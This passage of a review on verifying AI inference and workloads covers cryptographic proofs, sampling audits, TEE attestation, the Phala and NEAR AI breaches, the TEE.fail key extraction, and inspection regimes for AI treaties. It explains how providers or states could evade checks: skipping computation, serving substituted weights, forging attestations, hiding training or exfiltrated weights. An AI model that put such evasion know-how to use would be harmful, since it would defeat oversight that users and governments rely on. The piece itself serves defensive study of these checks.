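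Both systems prove an integer model, while providers normally serve models in floating point. For Qwen2.5-32B, Sable's integer model produced the same greedy token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions in a Wikipedia test set, compared with 95.5% for an ordinary 8-bit version. Sable's benchmark scores were closer to the original's, at 81.8% versus 83.2% on the general-knowledge test MMLU and 88.0% versus 88.6% on the mathematics test GSM8K.

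A proof, though, depends on the exact tokens. If the two models had an independent 86.3% chance of agreeing at each position, they would produce the same first 20 tokens only about 5% of the time. Real answers are probably more predictable than Wikipedia text, but a long answer from the floating-point model would still usually contain a token that the integer model would not have chosen. An honest provider could not prove that answer if the rule required every token to match. Song adds that if the provider sometimes fails to produce a proof, the pattern of failures can leak information about the hidden computation.

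The provider could serve the integer model itself. Solberg's software for doing this, when handling 32 requests at once, generated tokens at 79% of the speed of an ordinary 8-bit version and took 2.7 times as long to process the prompts. Customers would also get a slightly less accurate model. Storing some attention values with 12 bits instead of 8 would remove about a third of the accuracy gap, measured by how well the model predicts text, but Solberg estimates it would increase proving time by 30% to 68%. A looser standard for matching tokens, like FlashProve's optional one, would let the provider keep its floating-point model but would also make cheating easier.

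### Proving a random sample

Another way to speed up proving is to prove only part of the computation. Anchuri and colleagues have the provider commit to all the intermediate values in a Merkle tree. The verifier then follows a few random paths from the output back to the input and checks the values along them. Proving takes milliseconds instead of minutes. They tested this on ResNet-18 image classifiers and Llama-2-7B. The method has weaker soundness than a full proof because a few paths can miss a small change. It also relies on different models producing clearly different intermediate values. It suits repeated audits, since the chance of detection grows with each one.

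FlashProve-Next, by the independent researcher Song, combines sampling with zero-knowledge proofs. The provider runs its usual floating-point software and records intermediate values. After the reply is finished, it commits to those values, and a hash of the commitment selects random blocks of work to prove. The proof allows for normal rounding and recomputes each selected block from its recorded inputs, so rounding errors do not build up from one block to the next. The provider can also keep its hidden prompt secret, since it commits to the prompt in advance.

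If half of the work is bad, the chance that one random sample misses it is 1/2, and the chance that 105 samples all miss it is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The provider can retry in private because the proof takes its random numbers from a hash. After 2⁶⁴ attempts, the chance that at least one has passed with bad work is at most 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹, which is below Song's target of 2⁻⁴⁰. FlashProve-Next takes 315 samples in total, 105 from each of three pools of work.

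At the default threshold, a provider could skip almost half of the computation, or replace almost half of the tokens, in every reply and still pass. Song argues that realistic cheating would affect more of the work than this. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes all of the work bad, and quantizing every matrix product made 68% of it bad under an earlier accounting rule and 100% under the scheme's stricter one. But some savings are hard to catch at any threshold. On texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, Song estimates that a provider could save up to 34–55% of the computation by ignoring earlier tokens that receive little attention, with effects no larger than those of normal rounding. Recording one more value per attention step reduces this to 19–37%. A provider could also agree to a stricter threshold, but lowering it to 10% takes 691 samples per pool and makes proving about 6.6 times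 as much work.

Song tested the rounding limits on five models and found no false rejections in about 3.8 million checks. The proofs were tested on a much smaller scale. A proof for Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds on a GPU. It used 153 samples instead of 315, random numbers from an outside source, and a weaker target of 2⁻²⁰. The run on a 4-billion-parameter model was a development test with a handful of samples. A proof for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model took 1.49 seconds, but it left the sampled weights public.

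## What does attested hardware add, and could an AI agreement rely on these methods?

Attestation takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof because it relies on a chip's signature instead of a mathematical proof. The provider runs the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's operator. The chip then signs a statement identifying the code the provider loaded. Several companies already sell inference this way, and *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing the approach in November 2026.

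### From the chip to the customer

The customer's software checks the machine before it sends a prompt.

1. As the machine starts, the chip measures each piece of software by hashing it. It combines each new hash with the previous result, M_new = H(M_old, component), so the final value depends on every component and on their order.
2. The chip signs the final value with a private key. The chip's maker issues a certificate for that key.
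3. The provider publishes its source code, so anyone can build the program and work out what the measurement should be.
4. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the two measurements. If they match, it encrypts the prompt so that only the measured code can read it.

The measurement covers what the machine loads at launch, but the inference software usually reads the weights from disk later. A provider could therefore present a valid attestation and still serve a quantized copy. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells TEE-based inference, addresses this with Modelwrap, which splits the weights into 4-kilobyte blocks and hashes them in a Merkle tree, as Sable does with its polynomial values, to get a 32-byte root hash. Tinfoil puts the root hash into the machine's start-up settings, which the chip measures. The operating system checks every block against the root hash as it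 reads the weights, and returns an error if any bit is wrong. The attestation covers both the expected hash and the code that does this check.

If the weights are public, anyone can download them, run Modelwrap and compare the root hashes. If the weights are secret, customers can check only whether the hash has changed. An attestation can also cover hidden instructions, number formats and the sampling rule if they are part of the measured software.

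Modelwrap adds about 0.8% to the size of the stored model, and loading from a fast disk takes about 80% longer. The provider normally loads the model once, when the server starts. Modelwrap adds no delay after that, although the TEE's own protections can slow inference somewhat. FlashProve, which also keeps the weights secret, multiplies the resources needed for inference by more than 70.

### What can go wrong

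To get this speed, the customer has to trust the chip's maker, the firmware that starts the chip, and the provider's configuration of the machine. Two incidents in November 2026 involved configuration errors and ordinary software bugs.

The first came to light after the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many AI providers, disconnected three of those providers. One was apparently Phala, which sells only TEE-based inference. Miller reports that the breached Phala server was running in a developer bypass mode, and that the attack also relied on breaching Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Miller thinks a properly used TEE should have stopped the exploit.

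At NEAR AI, the flaw was in software inside the protected area. The company served models with SGLang, which has an administrative route for updating weights that can run code contained in the data it receives. NEAR AI had never set a password for it. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker reached such a route through a second bug, in NEAR AI's own proxy, and ran malicious code. Attestation at launch does not prevent this, because the measured program can match the one the provider published and still contain the bug. An intruder who can run code there could probably also change the weights in memory, which a disk check like Modelwrap's would miss.

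Publishing the code helps only if someone reviews it well. Reviewers at teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, had noted in August that the routes needed no password, but they missed both steps of the attack. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services.

Physical attacks are harder to fix with better software. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA's white paper on confidential computing for its H100 chip puts "Sophisticated Physical attacks" out of scope. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published *TEE.fail*, an attack in which they placed a device built for less than $1,000 between a processor and its memory and extracted Intel attestation keys. Anyone with such a key can sign false attestations, and the researchers used this to run AI workloads that appeared to have NVIDIA's protections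 but did not.

A customer can reasonably hope that a provider will keep intruders from physically tampering with the machines in its data centre. Under an AI agreement, however, the party being checked owns the machines and may be a state with its own laboratories. *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* (Trager, 2025) distinguishes developers who check systems they control from outsiders who must check a system someone else operates. Attestation is much weaker evidence for the outsiders. They would need to guard the machines against tampering, or use evidence that doesn't depend on a secret inside the chip.

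### Is the public using the approved model?

Suppose an agreement allows companies to deploy only models that an evaluator has approved. If the evaluator recorded a commitment to the weights, either attestation or a proof like FlashProve's can link later answers to those weights. Attestation is more practical today because every customer can check it on every request. That would make it hard for a company to give inspectors the approved model and everyone else a different one.

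However, the weights are only part of what the evaluator tested. The same model can behave differently with other hidden instructions, more tools or weaker safety filters, so the commitment has to include these too. Each update then needs a new approval, unless a rule exempts minor changes. Matching commitments also don't show that the evaluation was good, or that the company isn't running an unapproved model for its own staff.

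### Is the data centre running only inference?

An agreement could also pause training while letting companies serve existing models. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) uses "inference-only verification" to mean checking that monitored chips run only inference from permitted models. Inspectors could re-run a sample of the declared work or ask for proofs of it. They would also need a way to detect undeclared work.

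Electrical measurements might reveal undeclared training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of a GPU's supply current with a Rogowski coil, a sensor that loops around a cable. Kimpson fitted a detector only to permitted work (inference and idling), so it needed no examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When hidden training alternated with declared inference, the detector caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

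The results are strong, but scaling up the monitoring would be difficult. At one false alarm per 8.8 hours, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. This rate is uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm. Even so, inspectors would need to combine readings or require repeated alarms before acting.

The detector also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. Kimpson found that if the recording leaves out idle periods, the failure is obvious because the detector is in alarm for 99.97% of declared idle time. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector can miss later training and raise no alarm on declared work. Inspectors would therefore have to control what runs while they make the recording.

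Even a perfect detector would not settle what counts as training, because modern training often includes a great deal of inference. INTELLECT-2's volunteers, for example, ran inference to produce training data. A data centre could truthfully report that it runs only inference while producing training data for another site. To find that out, inspectors would need to know where the outputs go.

### Does declared work explain the traffic?

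Inspectors could record the data leaving a data centre, pick some of it at random, and ask the operator for the model, prompt and seed behind it. They could then check the text with Token-DiFR or Cankaya's bit-exact method. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses such checks to limit how much stolen information a compromised server could hide in ordinary answers.

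Much of the data leaving a data centre, such as backups, software updates and system logs, isn't model output. It has to be explained some other way, and each exception gives the operator somewhere to hide data. Providers also encrypt their customers' traffic, so the operator would have to let inspectors match the encrypted data to the original text without exposing private conversations. Inspectors must also know about every cable leaving the building. A training run that fits inside one building may send nothing out until it is finished, when someone could carry the weights away on a disk.

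### Work that nobody declared

A valid proof for one answer does not show that nothing else ran. A data centre with 10,000 chips could use 9,000 of them to serve an approved model, with a valid proof for every answer, while the other 1,000 train a banned model. Checking more answers would not expose the training, because inspectors cannot select work that the operator leaves off the list. The earlier spot-check formula holds only if inspectors draw their sample from all the work.

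The operator in effect has to prove a negative, a burden that *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) discusses. One approach is to account for all the computing capacity. Ten thousand chips provide 240,000 chip-hours a day. If the declared work needs 228,000, then 12,000 chip-hours, or 5%, are unexplained. They could be idle time, repairs, or 500 chips training a model around the clock. An operator could hide more by claiming that the declared work took longer than it did, so inspectors would have to measure how fast the declared software runs on those chips. They could also use electric current sensors to check that supposedly idle chips are idle.

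They would also need to re-run randomly chosen work on machines that both sides trust. The operator could rig its own machines, and would worry that the inspectors' machines might leak its weights or its customers' prompts. One solution is a jointly controlled, air-gapped auditing site, which has no network connection to the outside. Cankaya, who has been drafting a design for such a system, has since concluded that zero-knowledge proofs are closer to practical use than assumed in the draft. These proofs could remove much of the need for a cumbersome air-gapped site. Cankaya also sees promise in ways of capturing evidence that are less invasive than tapping network cables.

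High proving costs matter less to inspectors than to ordinary customers, because inspectors need proofs for only a sample of requests. If a proof costs 90 times as much as the inference, proving one request in 10,000 adds about 0.9% to the cost of inference. FlashProve hides the weights, but a full record of traffic and computing could still reveal who a company's customers are and what they use its models for. Harack treats this as a trade-off between transparency and security, and it would be especially difficult for a state that runs military work on the same chips.

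All of this applies only to data centres that inspectors know about. *We Need AI Treaties. This Is How We Get Them*, a June 2026 podcast episode from the Center for Humane Technology, discusses the possibility that a country would build a secret one underground. Finding it would take satellites, intelligence or records of chip sales, and verifiable inference would not help until it was found.

### Could an agreement rely on these tools?

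Anthropic suggests uses for provable inference ranging from consumer products to internal security. For agreements, it says only that such proofs could be part of a toolkit for checking compliance with "AI pacing requirements", meaning limits on the speed of AI development.

Supporters argue that better tools would change which agreements are possible. On the same podcast, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, gives the example of seismic monitoring, which made it possible to police a ban on nuclear tests. Tom Milton, who spoke about verification technology on the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2026, runs Amodo, a company that works on inference verification. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, he argues that AI deals will need verification as nuclear ones did. He wants the British government to start by working with existing projects, which would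 presumably benefit companies like Amodo.

In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a review posted on the forum LessWrong on December 1, 2026, David (in Somerville) writes that the tools are not ready to deploy, so a treaty that paused training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Working verification tools would let the data centres turn back on. Governments could then keep AI services running for hospitals and companies, so they would give up much less by signing and might agree more easily. David is not an expert and used AI agents heavily for the research, but the argument doesn't depend on technical details.

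A Machine Intelligence Research Institute report that estimates the feasibility of many verification mechanisms called the research nascent (Scher, 2025). *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, an account of a two-day workshop in Berkeley, describes an "orphaned problem" that influential people had noticed but nobody had organised to solve. That has begun to change. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop on confidential computing, proofs, re-execution and sensors, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). But the evidence so far consists of tests on separate parts: a proof of one answer, a re-run of one log, a current sensor on a GPU. An agreement would need these parts to work together at a site whose owner is trying to defeat them.

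An AI agreement would also need people to run these methods. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, notes that inspectors at the international nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI also differs from arms control in what inspectors would look for. The nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, but the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon.

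Inference-only verification avoids that judgement by treating all training at monitored sites as a violation, so it would stop the medical model too. Lui thinks the field should keep working on this approach but warns against relying on it alone. The alternative is to verify training itself, for example by checking that a run stays below an agreed amount of computation. This would let some training continue, but Lui considers it technically harder.
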